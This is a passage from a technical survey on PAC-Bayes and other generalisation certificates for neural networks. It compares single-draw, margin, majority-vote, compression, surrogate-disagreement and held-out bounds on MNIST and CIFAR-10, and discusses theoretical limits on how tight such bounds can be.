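*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* proves a version with the same log ratio and a simpler measure of the gap. This bound assumes that a fixed procedure turns the data into a posterior, and it holds only for a draw from that posterior, not for every posterior at once.

The average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over the posterior is the KL divergence, so the only new drawback of certifying a single draw is that its log ratio may be above average. For two normal distributions of equal width, the log ratio has a standard deviation of √(2·KL). If the 600-unit network's divergence of 5,144 came entirely from moving the centre, the standard deviation would be about 101, and a draw one standard deviation worse than average would raise the certificate by about 0.2 points. A single draw also needs no Monte Carlo estimate of the training error,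 because one can count its mistakes directly.

The log ratio is awkward to minimise in training because it depends on the particular weights drawn (*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, 2024). In *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, Viallard and colleagues (2021) replace it with a Rényi divergence, which depends only on the two distributions. They aim to leave the guarantee almost unchanged, but the effect depends on the order α. For the 600-unit network, again assuming equal widths, order 2 doubles the divergence and gives a certificate of about 25%. Order 1.03 keeps the certificate under 17%, although the confidence term grows as α approaches 1. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) applies single-draw bounds to randomly weighted votes.

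A single draw still contains the noise, so its test error is on average that of the randomised network, 3.4% here, rather than the ordinary network's 1.8%. Narrowing the posterior would bring the draw closer to the mean, but would also increase the divergence term in the bound. Drawing many networks and keeping the best barely raises the bound, but it would help only if their errors differed a lot.

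### Margins

Margin arguments bound the error of the mean network itself. The *margin* of an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. As Lemire Paquin and colleagues explain, Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) restrict the posterior to weights whose scores all stay within γ/4 of the mean network's, so the noise changes a margin by less than γ/2. If the mean network misclassifies an example, every noisy copy therefore has a margin below γ/2 on that example. A PAC-Bayes bound on how often noisy copies have margins below γ/2 thus also bounds the mean network's error.

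The bound is looser for two reasons. Training examples with a margin below γ count as errors even if the network classifies them correctly, and the noise must be small enough to keep all scores nearly unchanged, which raises the divergence. A similar method by Banerjee and colleagues (2020) leaves a term in its bound for the chance that noise changes the margin substantially, and this term does not shrink with more data.

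Lemire Paquin and colleagues evaluated one margin bound on MNIST for networks with a single hidden layer, and it was 100% at the real number of training images. Its complexity term grows with 1/γ². With 60,000 examples and γ at a tenth of its largest permitted value, the factor multiplying the weight distances is about 1.25, whereas the entire right-hand side for the 600-unit network above was 0.094.

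*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) develops another conversion that works for any classifier and makes fuller use of the classifier's resistance to noise. But *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022) describes a noise-based bound for fixed networks that becomes vacuous in practice because it grows as the smallest input to any neuron on the training data approaches zero.

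### Networks whose average has a formula

Letarte, Germain and colleagues (2019), in *Dichotomize and Generalize*, chose networks whose average over the noise one can write down. Each neuron outputs only the sign of its input, +1 or −1. If its weights are normal with mean w and variance 1, its average output for an input x is

erf( w·x / (√2·‖x‖) ),

where erf is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. For a network with a hidden layer, the average is a sum over all patterns of hidden signs. With 100 hidden units there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so they usually estimate the sum by sampling.

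The averaged network F is a fixed function. For labels y of +1 or −1, its *linear loss*, ½(1 − yF(x)), equals the share of noisy networks that misclassify x. The certificate therefore bounds F's linear loss with no added term. But classifying with F requires taking its sign, which amounts to a majority vote of the noisy networks, and the bound on that vote's error again includes the factor of two.

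On two-class MNIST, their network had a test error of 5.2% and certificates of 16.0% for linear loss and 32.0% for classification error. With a prior trained on half of the data, the test error was 2.7% and the certificates were 3.3% for linear loss and 6.6% for classification error. An ordinary network had a test error of 1.8%.

Depth loosens the bound further. To keep the average computable, the method treats a deep network as a tree in which each neuron appears many times, and every copy adds to the divergence. With three hidden layers of 100 units, a change in the first layer's weights adds 10,000 times as much to the divergence as it would without the copies.

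Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *Differentiable PAC–Bayes Objectives with Partially Aggregated Neural Networks*, avoid both problems by averaging exactly over the final layer only and certifying the randomised network. The exact average makes training less noisy. When they trained with a standard gradient estimate instead, the certificates were 100%. With the exact average, a network with three hidden layers of ReLU units had a test error of 5.6% and a certificate of 16.0%. When they reran Letarte and colleagues' method, the fixed network had a slightly lower test error, 5.3%, but a certificate of 40.8%, half of which comes from the doubling.

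### An ordinary network as a vote

Biggs and Guedj (2022), in *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, reversed the construction by first training a network with one hidden layer using ordinary stochastic gradient descent, then looking for a randomised predictor whose majority vote is that network. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024) calls their bound the first non-vacuous one that applies directly to the learned model.

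For two classes and erf hidden units, the construction is exact. Each voter picks one hidden unit at random, with probability proportional to the size of its output weight, adds normal noise to the unit's input weights, and votes with the sign of the result, reversed if the output weight is negative. The average vote is the network's output divided by a positive number, so the sign of the average vote always gives the same class as the network.

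Single voters are often wrong, so the bound uses committees of T voters:

true risk of the network ≤ 2 × the largest p with kl(L̂_T||p) ≤ ( Tκ + log(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where L̂_T is the committee's average training error and κ is an upper limit on the divergence for one voter. Suppose 55% of voters are right about an image. A single voter errs 45% of the time, but a committee of 500 errs only about 1.4% of the time. The price is a divergence 500 times as large. Larger committees reduce the noise and raise the divergence, much as narrowing a posterior does.

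The table gives their results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For the learnt priors, they trained the same network on the first 60% of the data, with the same starting weights.

| Hidden units | Task | Test error | Certificate, data-free prior | Certificate, learnt prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erf | MNIST, two classes | 3.8% | 83.7% | 28.6% |
| erf | Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 8.5% | 42.6% | 29.7% |
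| erf | MNIST, ten classes | 4.6% | 77.2% | 49.0% |
| GELU | MNIST, ten classes | 4.3% | 69.3% | 29.3% |
| erf | Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 15.0% | 98.4% | 72.7% |
| GELU | Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 15.3% | 97.6% | 56.8% |

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The ten-class figures are weaker evidence because the network is only approximately a majority vote when there are ten classes. They are based on the assumption that the network's risk is at most twice that of the randomised predictor. Biggs and Guedj checked this assumption on the test set, so a bound that relies on the check no longer comes from the training data alone.

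Training does not involve the bound, so the network gives up no accuracy to get a lower certificate. However, the certificates are far above the test errors, even with learnt priors. A held-out bound from 10,000 test images would be about 4.2% for the two-class MNIST network. In preliminary CIFAR-10 experiments, the randomised predictors had training errors above 50%, so doubling led to bounds of about 110% to 120%, too high to be useful. The C-bound and similar alternatives to doubling all gave worse results.

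### Measuring the damage done by noise

Doubling ignores something that one can measure, namely how many extra mistakes the noise causes on the training data. Lemire Paquin and colleagues use this measurement. If the noise raises the training loss by A and the true risk by B, then

true risk of the mean network = true risk of the randomised network − A + (A − B).

PAC-Bayes bounds the randomised network's risk, and A, the error that the noise adds on the training data, can be measured. Only A − B is left to bound, where B is the error that the noise adds on new data. This difference is small if the noise adds about the same error in both cases.

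Certifying the mean network instead of the noisy one can lower the certificate by no more than the error the noise adds. For the MNIST network certified at 31.6%, noise raised the test error by 3.6 points. If it raised the training error by the same amount and bounding A − B added nothing to the certificate, the mean network's certificate would be 28.0%, still more than 22 points above its test error of 5.6%.

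In practice, bounding A − B adds a large term, because the bound has to hold for every mean network that training might have chosen. The method assumes a smooth loss and a cap on the size of the weights, so it replaces classification error with a smooth substitute that is never smaller. The added term grows with the noise, the size of the weights, and how sharply the network's outputs respond to changes in the weights, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

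For networks with one hidden layer of erf units on MNIST, the smoothness bound and the margin bound were both 100%. To compare the two, Lemire Paquin and colleagues computed them as if there were 6 billion or 100 billion training images. They also used the largest sensitivities seen during training instead of proven limits, which favours their method. Doubling the width of the network raised the smoothness bound by about 21% to 30% and the margin bound by 37% to 69%, while the test error fell slightly. The smoothness bound therefore follows the test error better, but it provides no useful certificate at realistic sample sizes.

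### Where the noisy copies err

Leblanc and Germain propose a general framework for turning a guarantee on the randomised network into one for a single predictor. The framework starts from an *oracle bound*, which contains quantities that depend on the unknown data distribution.

Two such quantities are enough for an exact conversion. Let a be the randomised network's error rate on the examples that the fixed network gets wrong, and b its error rate on those the fixed network gets right. Then, as long as a is greater than b,

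true risk of the fixed network = (true risk of the randomised network − b) / (a − b).

For a majority vote, a is at least one half and b is at least zero, which gives the factor of two again. A proof that a is at least 0.9 would turn the 16.1% certificate into 17.9% instead of 32.2%. A noisy copy probably repeats most of the original network's mistakes, so a high value of a is plausible for the mean network.

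Proving it from the training data is harder. A network that fits 99.9% of 55,000 training images leaves only 55 mistakes from which to estimate a, and training has already influenced those mistakes. Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that this framework is mainly applied to votes rather than to mean networks.

### Does the total gap shrink?

Several of these methods have results on the same two-class MNIST task, at confidence levels between 95% and 97.5%. The vote in the second row has no published test error.

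| Certified predictor | Prior | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, randomised network | Data-free | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| The same posterior, majority vote | Data-free | – | 32.2% |
| Biggs and Guedj (2021), randomised network | Data-free | 5.6% | 16.0% |
| Letarte and colleagues, fixed network | Data-free | 5.2% | 32.0% |
| Biggs and Guedj (2022), fixed network | Data-free | 3.8% | 83.7% |
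| Biggs and Guedj (2022), fixed network | Learnt | 3.8% | 28.6% |
| Letarte and colleagues, fixed network | Learnt | 2.7% | 6.6% |

With data-free priors, removing the noise has made the total gap larger. The fixed networks have certificates at least twice as high as the randomised ones, although their test errors differ by at most about two points. Removing the noise also removes the error it added, but the bound gains a factor of two, a larger divergence, or both. Certifying a single draw from the noisy network avoids most of this increase, but only because the draw keeps the noise.

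Converting the certificate by doubling it adds less when the prior is learnt, because the certificate is smaller to begin with. For the fully connected MNIST network with a learnt centre, doubling raises the certificate from 2.8% to 5.6%, compared with a held-out bound of 2.2% for the noise-free network at the prior's centre.

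## Do certificates that avoid distributions over weights come closer to test error?

Some methods certify one fixed network without putting a distribution over its weights. Their bounds replace the divergence with the length of the network's description, its disagreement with another predictor, or the distance its weights moved in training. On MNIST, several of these certificates come within a few points of the test error. The tightest ones need extra images, and if those images are labeled, a held-out bound computed from them is even tighter.

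### Counting the bits in a network

A compression bound is a union bound with unequal shares. A code fixed before training assigns each network a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. A network with a string of l bits gets a share of 2⁻ˡ/l² of the failure probability, and these shares add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code then satisfies

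kl(training error || true risk) ≤ ( l·log 2 + 2·log l + log(1/δ) ) / n.

Bazinet and colleagues use a slightly tighter version with exact binomial probabilities.

With 60,000 images, each kilobyte used to store the network adds about 0.092 to the right-hand side, almost as much as the whole divergence adds for Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network. Storing that network's 471,000 weights as 32-bit numbers would add 174, so the network must be compressed heavily. Lotfi and colleagues do this by training in a random subspace. The weights are w₀ + Az, where a random seed fixes the starting weights w₀ and the matrix A, and training changes only the short list of numbers z. They then round these numbers to a few distinct values and give the more common values shorter codes.

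Zhou and colleagues used a compression bound in 2019. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Zhou and colleagues' certificate for LeNet-5 on MNIST as about 46% and that of Lotfi and colleagues as 11.6%, with a test error of about 1% for both. By the formula above, a certificate of 11.6% requires the compressed network to fit in at most 1.3 kilobytes, even if it makes no training errors.

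The 11.6% certificate is about ten points below the 21.7% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got for a randomised convolutional network with a data-free prior. Lotfi and colleagues' prior seems to have been data-free too, as it was on CIFAR-10. If each network's training error was close to its test error, the right-hand side was about 0.09 for the compressed network and 0.11 for the randomised one. In that case, about eight of the ten points come from the compressed network's training error, which is lower because its weights have no noise. However, the certificate covers only a network trained in the subspace and rounded, not one trained in the ordinary way.

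### Rebuilding a network from a few examples

Another way to describe a network is to list the training examples that produced it. If the training procedure is fixed, including its random seed, then m examples determine the network, and the other n − m examples can test it. They are not quite a held-out set, because someone chose the m examples after seeing all the data. A union bound over the possible choices corrects for this:

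kl(error on the rest || true risk) ≤ ( log C(n, m) + 2·log(m + 1) + log(π²/6δ) ) / (n − m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m examples from n.

The correction is large. With 43,200 images and 99% confidence, a network built from 1% of the images has a certificate of at least 5.5%, even if it classifies all the others correctly. For a network built from 10% of the images, the minimum is 30%.

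Pick-To-Learn, an algorithm by Paccagnan and colleagues, chooses the examples in a way that allows a tighter bound. It trains a network on the examples picked so far, finds the remaining example with the highest loss, adds it and trains again. It stops when the network handles all the remaining examples well enough, or when it has picked a set number. Removing an example that it never picked would not change its choices. If k is the number of picked examples plus the number of errors on the rest, the certificate is the ε above k/n that solves

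(δ/n) · Σⱼ [ C(j, k)/C(n, k) ] · (1 − ε)^−(n−j) = 1, with j running from k to n − 1.

In effect, this formula counts each picked example as an error and adds a small allowance for chance. If 432 of 43,200 images are picked and the network makes no errors on the rest, the bound is about 1.2% instead of 5.5%. The method needs no extra data, but it retrains the network repeatedly, and the certificate covers only the network this process produces.

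### Borrowing a certificate from another network

Bazinet and colleagues use networks like these as *surrogates* for an ordinary network f, the target. If f makes an error on an image, then either the surrogate h makes an error too, or the two disagree. Therefore

true risk of f ≤ true risk of h + probability that f and h disagree.

A certificate for h bounds the first term. The second term doesn't depend on labels, so one can bound it by counting how often f and h disagree on unlabelled images that neither network has trained on, then applying the binomial formula used for held-out bounds. The method puts no conditions on how f was trained.

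In their MNIST experiment, the target was a convolutional network with a test error of 0.50%. They set aside 6,000 training images for validation and 10,800 for measuring disagreement, which left 43,200. For CIFAR-10, the target was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and its test error was 5.8%. They set aside 9,000 images for measuring disagreement. The table shows the certificates for both targets at 99% confidence, averaged over five runs.

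| Surrogate | MNIST target | CIFAR-10 target |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn network | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Randomised network | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Network trained on the best non-random subset | 21.5% | 81.7% |

The surrogate in the first row has an ordinary held-out bound. Because the subset is random, the remaining labelled images serve as a test set, and the bound needs no complexity term.

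The compressed and randomised surrogates also depend heavily on held-out data. For the compressed MNIST surrogate, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on 20% of the images, then described only the later changes, in about 40 bytes. The surrogate's certificate was 2.5%, and disagreement added one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, they first trained on half of the images, and the compressed changes improved the network only marginally, if at all. The surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and a certificate of 20.2%. If the network's error was about 15% before those changes, a held-out bound from the remaining 18,000 images would have been about 16%.

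The randomised MNIST surrogate had a certificate of 2.3%, lower than the compressed one's, but disagreement with the target added 2.6 points. Noise in the weights makes the surrogate's predictions vary, so it disagrees with the target more often. The total of 4.8% bounds the error of the target, a separately trained network. Doubling the surrogate's certificate would give a similar bound, 4.6%, but for a majority vote of the noisy networks.

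A surrogate that is much less accurate than the target cannot give a tight certificate. The rate at which the two networks disagree is at least the difference between their error rates, so the certificate exceeds the target's test error by at least twice that difference. On CIFAR-10, the randomised surrogate had a test error of 11.3%, 5.5 points above the target's, so the certificate would be at least 16.8% even with unlimited data.

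The number of unlabelled images matters less. In a separate MNIST test, the bound varied a lot with fewer than 1,000 images but improved only slightly beyond that.

### Nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer

Göring and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule as their surrogate. It has no weights of its own and compares images by their features, which are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. They split the training data into five parts, or folds, and train a network on four of them. To classify a new image, they find the k training images with the most similar features and take the most common label among them.

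They also train the target network on all the data. The target can make an error only if at least one of three things happens: the nearest-neighbour rule makes an error, the rule disagrees with the four-fold network, or the four-fold network disagrees with the target. The certificate is therefore the sum

kl⁻¹(R, c) + kl⁻¹(D, c) + kl⁻¹(S, c′),

where R, D and S are the measured rates of these three events, and kl⁻¹ stands for inverting the binary kl with c or c′ as the right-hand side. They measure R and D on the fifth fold, and S on the standard test images without using the labels. The constants c and c′ account for chance and for choosing the best fold and k. With 10,000 images in each set, they are 0.0017 and 0.0015.

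The method requires training six networks instead of one, but it doesn't change how the target is trained. These are the results at 95% confidence.

| Network | MNIST test error | MNIST certificate | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, six hidden layers | 1.5% | 4.9% | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| Small vision transformer | 0.9% | 3.5% | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 13.0% |
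| ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 12.4% |

ResNet-50 has the smallest CIFAR-10 gap, 8.0 points. The abstract attributes the smallest gap to ResNet-18, whose gap in the tables is 8.3 points. The best MNIST certificate, 2.6%, covers an ordinary network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published a lower certificate, 1.6%, but for a randomised convolutional network with a learnt prior.

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour rule had an error of 5.7% and disagreed with the four-fold network on 1.8% of images. The four-fold network disagreed with the target on 1.2%. The three rates sum to 8.7%. Inverting the binary kl for each rate and adding the results gives about 11.7%, slightly below the reported average of 12.4%.

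This certificate could be computed without nearest neighbours. The four-fold network was not trained on the fifth fold, whose images have labels, so one could count its errors there directly and replace the first two terms with a single held-out bound. Göring and colleagues do not report the four-fold network's error, but the rates above put it between 3.9% and 7.5%. If it were 5%, the certificate for the target would be about 7.6%. Using nearest neighbours is useful for studying the features, but it loosens the bound.

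### Noise in the features and in the readout

Göring and colleagues also used nearest neighbours to study why certificates based on noisy weights are loose. They added independent normal noise with the same standard deviation to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the noisy network's accuracy with that of a nearest-neighbour rule on its features, averaging over ten draws of the noise. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, while the nearest-neighbour rule was still 84% accurate. The nearest-neighbour rule was also between 2 and 46 percentage points more accurate with other activation functions and with some training labels corrupted.

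They conclude that the *readout*, the final linear layer that turns features into class scores, is more fragile than the features. This could explain part of the error that noise adds in PAC-Bayes certificates, since those certificates cover the whole network, including the readout.

However, the comparison favours the nearest-neighbour rule. Noise in the earlier layers shifts the features of all the images, and the rule appears to compare each image with 40,000 labelled images whose features have shifted too, whereas the readout cannot adjust to the shift. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of damage to the readout's own weights from the effect of applying an intact readout to shifted features. Both sets of images also came from the training data. Finally, the noise was the same for every weight, whereas PAC-Bayes training can reduce it on the weights where it does the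 most harm.

### Distance from the starting weights

Norm-based bounds, which depend on the size of the weights, need neither extra data nor a surrogate, but they are usually far too large. Bazinet and colleagues computed one for their MNIST target and got about 3 million. Training on cross-entropy makes these bounds even larger because it keeps increasing the weights.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure how far the weights have moved from their starting values instead. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, their main quantity is

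κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖,

where vⱼ is the output weight of hidden unit j, and wⱼ and wⱼ⁰ are its final and initial input weights. A unit that hardly moves, or hardly affects the output, adds little to κ. Earlier bounds multiplied the total distance moved by the total size of the output weights. If only one of 2¹⁸ units moves and all the output weights are equal, κ is 512 times smaller than that product.

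When all the images are scaled to length 1, the bound is the training loss plus a multiple of κ/√n, a term for the initial network and a term for confidence. Lei and Xie also prove a lower limit on the complexity of these networks that nearly matches their upper limit, so a better analysis of the same family by this route could tighten the bound only slightly.

They trained networks with up to 2¹⁸ hidden units to tell 1s from 7s on MNIST (13,007 images) and airplanes from automobiles on CIFAR-10. They report that their bounds are below 1 even when the network has far more weights than images, but a bound below 1 can still be above the 50% error of guessing. They stopped training on MNIST once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data, which limits how far the weights can move.

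### Dividing the input space

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the possible inputs into K regions and count the training examples in each. Their bound is the training error plus an amount that depends on these counts, on K and on n. With the confidence settings they use, and equal numbers of examples in every region, the largest parts of that amount are roughly

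√( 1.7/K + 3.4·√((2/n)·log(2K/δ)) ) + 2.4·√( K·log(4K/δ)/n ).

More regions reduce the 1.7/K term but increase the last one.

Than and Phan computed the bound for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, using 200 regions. With randomly placed regions, the bounds were between 40% and 56%, for test errors between 12% and 30%. Than and Phan call the bounds non-vacuous, but Bazinet and colleagues call them vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues got bounds of 86.6% for their MNIST network and 90.6% for their CIFAR-10 network. Guessing has an error of 90% on both datasets.

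Much of this disagreement comes from dataset size. With equal regions, the full formula adds about 26 points on ImageNet at K = 200. With 60,000 examples, it adds about 50 points even at the best K, and uneven regions add more. Than and Phan acknowledge that their bound is vacuous for small datasets. On a collection of about 100,000 news items, their bounds were about 80% for classifiers with test errors near 2.5%.

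They also disagree about how to choose the regions. The theorem requires regions that don't depend on the training data. Bazinet and colleagues say that Than and Phan formed them by clustering the training set, and that random regions, the only valid choice without extra data, gave vacuous bounds. The current version of Than and Phan's paper uses random regions or clusters of the ImageNet validation images.

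A more serious problem is that the bound adds the same amount to every network's training error (36.65 points for random regions on ImageNet), so it ranks networks only by training error. A vision transformer with a test error of 20.3% has the lowest bound, 40.1%, while a network with a test error of 11.8% has a bound of 42.2%.

The theorem also cannot be correct as stated, because it is meant to hold for any network that depends on the training data. Suppose someone replaced all the ImageNet labels with random ones and stored the training images and their new labels in a lookup table. The table's training error would be zero, and the formula would bound its true risk at 36.65%, but its true risk would be 99.9%. The proof fails because it treats the training examples as independent draws even after the trained network is known, although a network that has memorised its examples contains a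 lot of information about them. Than and Phan's figures are therefore not valid certificates for trained networks, whether or not they are below the error of guessing.

### The same images as a held-out set

Bazinet et al. and Göring et al. used the extra images without labels, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 include labels for them. The last column of this table shows the held-out bound that these images would give for the target with their labels, at the certificate's confidence level. It assumes that the target's error on these images equals its published test error.

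| Method and target | Extra images | Test error | Certificate | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues, MNIST, convolutional | 10,800 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Göring and colleagues, MNIST, ResNet-18 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9,000 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10,000 | 4.7% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
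| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.7% |

The held-out bound is lower in every case, and on CIFAR-10 it is less than half the certificate. The disagreement methods are useful when unlabelled images are plentiful and labels are expensive. Someone who can afford to label one or two thousand more images would usually do better by testing the target on them directly.

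When Than and Phan build regions by clustering 50,000 validation images, their formula adds about 26.5 points to the training error. A held-out bound from the same images would exceed the measured error by about 0.3 points.

Compression bounds, Pick-To-Learn and Lei and Xie's bound need no extra images, so this comparison does not apply to them. One could still hold out part of the training data, but the network would lose some accuracy.

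### What a tight certificate of this kind explains

The tightest certificates based on disagreement explain little about why the gap exists. Like held-out bounds, they rely on errors measured on images the surrogate didn't train on, and they don't identify which property of the trained weights a better PAC-Bayes bound should use.

A compression bound explains more, because it needs only the training data. If about a kilobyte can describe a network that classifies MNIST well, there are too few networks with such short descriptions for one of them to fit 60,000 labels by luck. This partly explains why the compressed network has low test error. It only suggests an explanation for a network trained in the ordinary way, because nobody has described that network so briefly.

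Göring and colleagues argue that their three terms show where generalisation succeeds or fails. They trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, some with up to 20% of the labels replaced at random. As networks get wider, test error can rise to a peak near the width at which they can just fit all the training labels, then fall again. The nearest-neighbour error fell steadily with width, and only the disagreement between the nearest-neighbour rule and the network peaked. This suggests that the features kept improving with width, but that the readout used them poorly near the peak.

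Göring and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with a penalty that pushed apart the features of images in the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards 10%, about what guessing would give. The nearest-neighbour rule also got worse. They take this as evidence that keeping the features of same-class images close together is a cause of good generalisation.

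The experiment shows that a network can fit its training data perfectly with features that are useless for new images. Its support for the causal claim is weaker, because the penalty acted on every hidden layer and may have changed more than the distances between images. The nearest-neighbour error on new images is also a test error, for a different classifier on the same features, so it should rise when the network's own test error rises. It does not explain why ordinary training produces good features.

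## Is there a limit to how tight a bound can be?

Much of the slack described so far comes from choices researchers can change, such as the training objective or the centre of the prior. Within a particular kind of bound, some slack remains whatever choices they make. No theorem can rule out tight bounds altogether, because held-out bounds already come within about half a percentage point of the test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

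### Uniform convergence on the networks that training reaches

Uniform convergence bounds, which cover every network in a family at once, are usually vacuous when the family is a whole architecture. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves that restricting the family to the networks that training actually produces can fail to fix this, even when the family is made as small as possible.

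The tightest possible uniform convergence bound leaves out a set of unlucky datasets with a total probability of at most δ, and covers only the networks that training produces from the remaining datasets. It equals the largest difference between the true risk of any of these networks and its error on any of the remaining datasets, including those it was not trained on.

Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label, and D noise coordinates, which are normally distributed around zero and unrelated to the label. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on m training examples. Its weights on the noise coordinates are then the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by that example's label of +1 or −1.

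The classifier's output times the correct label is positive when the prediction is correct. The signal contributes 4 to this product for every input. For a fresh input, the noise contributes almost nothing if D is much larger than m, so the classifier is nearly always right. For a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32, for a total of about 36. If the noise in that example is reversed and the signal and label stay the same, the noise contributes about −32. The total is then about −28, so the classifier gets the example wrong.

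Reversing the noise in every training example therefore produces a dataset on which the classifier has an error of 100%. Since the noise is symmetric around zero, the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. When δ is at most 1/4, too few datasets are excluded to remove one from every such pair, so at least one pair remains. The classifier trained on the original dataset in that pair has a true risk of at most a small number ε but an error of 100% on the reversed dataset, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. The bound is nearly vacuous even if every classifier in the family has a low true risk.

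Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect experimentally in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The network had to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 65,000, although its test error was low and fell as the training set grew. The effect depends on the task. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly.

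For MNIST the evidence is less direct. Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks on one image at a time and computed two published bounds based on the size of the weights. Using four times as many training images reduced the test error by a factor of about 1.8 but made the bounds about 2.6 times larger. The bounds scaled better with the number of training images when each training step used more images.

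### Which PAC-Bayes bounds this affects

The theorem applies to PAC-Bayes bounds converted to cover a fixed network, but not to the certificates for randomised networks that make up most of the earlier tables. Nagarajan and Kolter examined two conversions. One adds to the bound the amounts by which noise in the weights changes the true risk and the training error. In the linear example, where the true risk is at most 1%, the resulting bound is at least 21%. The other conversion uses margins, like the method of Neyshabur and colleagues described earlier. A formula in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* shows that its bound is at least 96% in the same example.

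These results suggest why removing noise from the weights raised the bounds so much in the earlier comparisons. Setting the linear classifier's noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few weights, a low test error and a non-vacuous bound, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that ordinary networks also combine a simple part, which makes most of the predictions, with small irregularities specific to the training set. Adding noise to the weights or compressing the network may give tighter bounds because it suppresses these irregularities.

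The theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, which also restrict how far the training error can exceed the true risk, and it does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with an explicit penalty on their weights. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020) that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate and separately bound the difference between the surrogate and the trained network. The disagreement certificates in the previous section take a similar approach, using fresh images to measure the difference.

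### Bounds that ignore the algorithm or the data distribution

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a limit for bounds of any form, not just those based on uniform convergence. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true risk for every training algorithm and every data distribution. No bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting. By their definition, a setting is overparameterised when there are too few examples for any algorithm to do well on all the distributions under consideration, regardless of the number of weights.

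Suppose there are d images and a family of classifiers that can label them in every possible way. Someone picks the true labelling at random, and the training set reveals the labels of at most n images. One algorithm outputs a fixed labelling whenever it fits the training data. That labelling happens to be the true one, so the algorithm's true risk is zero. Another algorithm fits the training data and guesses the remaining labels. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its true risk is about (d − n)/(2d).

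Both algorithms can output the same labelling from the same training set, so a formula that uses only the labelling and the training set gives both the same number. That number is wrong by at least (d − n)/(4d) for one of them, which is at least 12.5 percentage points if the training set covers at most half of the images. Gastpar and colleagues prove that a formula that is accurate for the lucky algorithms at least half of the time must be wrong by about this much on roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and labelling.

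The images in this argument can be ordinary photographs, but the labels are arbitrary. The theorem therefore allows a bound to be tight for networks trained on MNIST, where similar images usually have the same label, but implies that such a bound must be loose for many other combinations. A PAC-Bayes prior can make a bound tight for the tasks of interest by favouring networks that suit them, but the bound is then looser for other tasks.

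A bound can remain loose even when it takes into account the algorithm that produced the network. Gastpar and colleagues consider labels computed by taking a weighted sum of d input digits and keeping the remainder after division by 11. With fewer than d examples, many sets of weights fit the data, and the algorithm must favour some of them. Any two different sets give different labels for 10/11 of the inputs, so the true risk is either 0 or about 91%. The training data often fit both a function that the algorithm favours and one that it would miss. Even with a full description of the algorithm, any estimate of the true risk is therefore off by at least 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time, compared with half of the time for a coin flip between 0 and 91%.

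Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether this matters for image classifiers. Neural networks can represent the two-label version of these functions, and some specially designed networks can learn them by gradient descent, but recognising digits is a very different task. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers state the distributions on which they expect a bound to be tight, or make assumptions about the algorithm that exclude the problem cases.

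### With 30 or 60 examples

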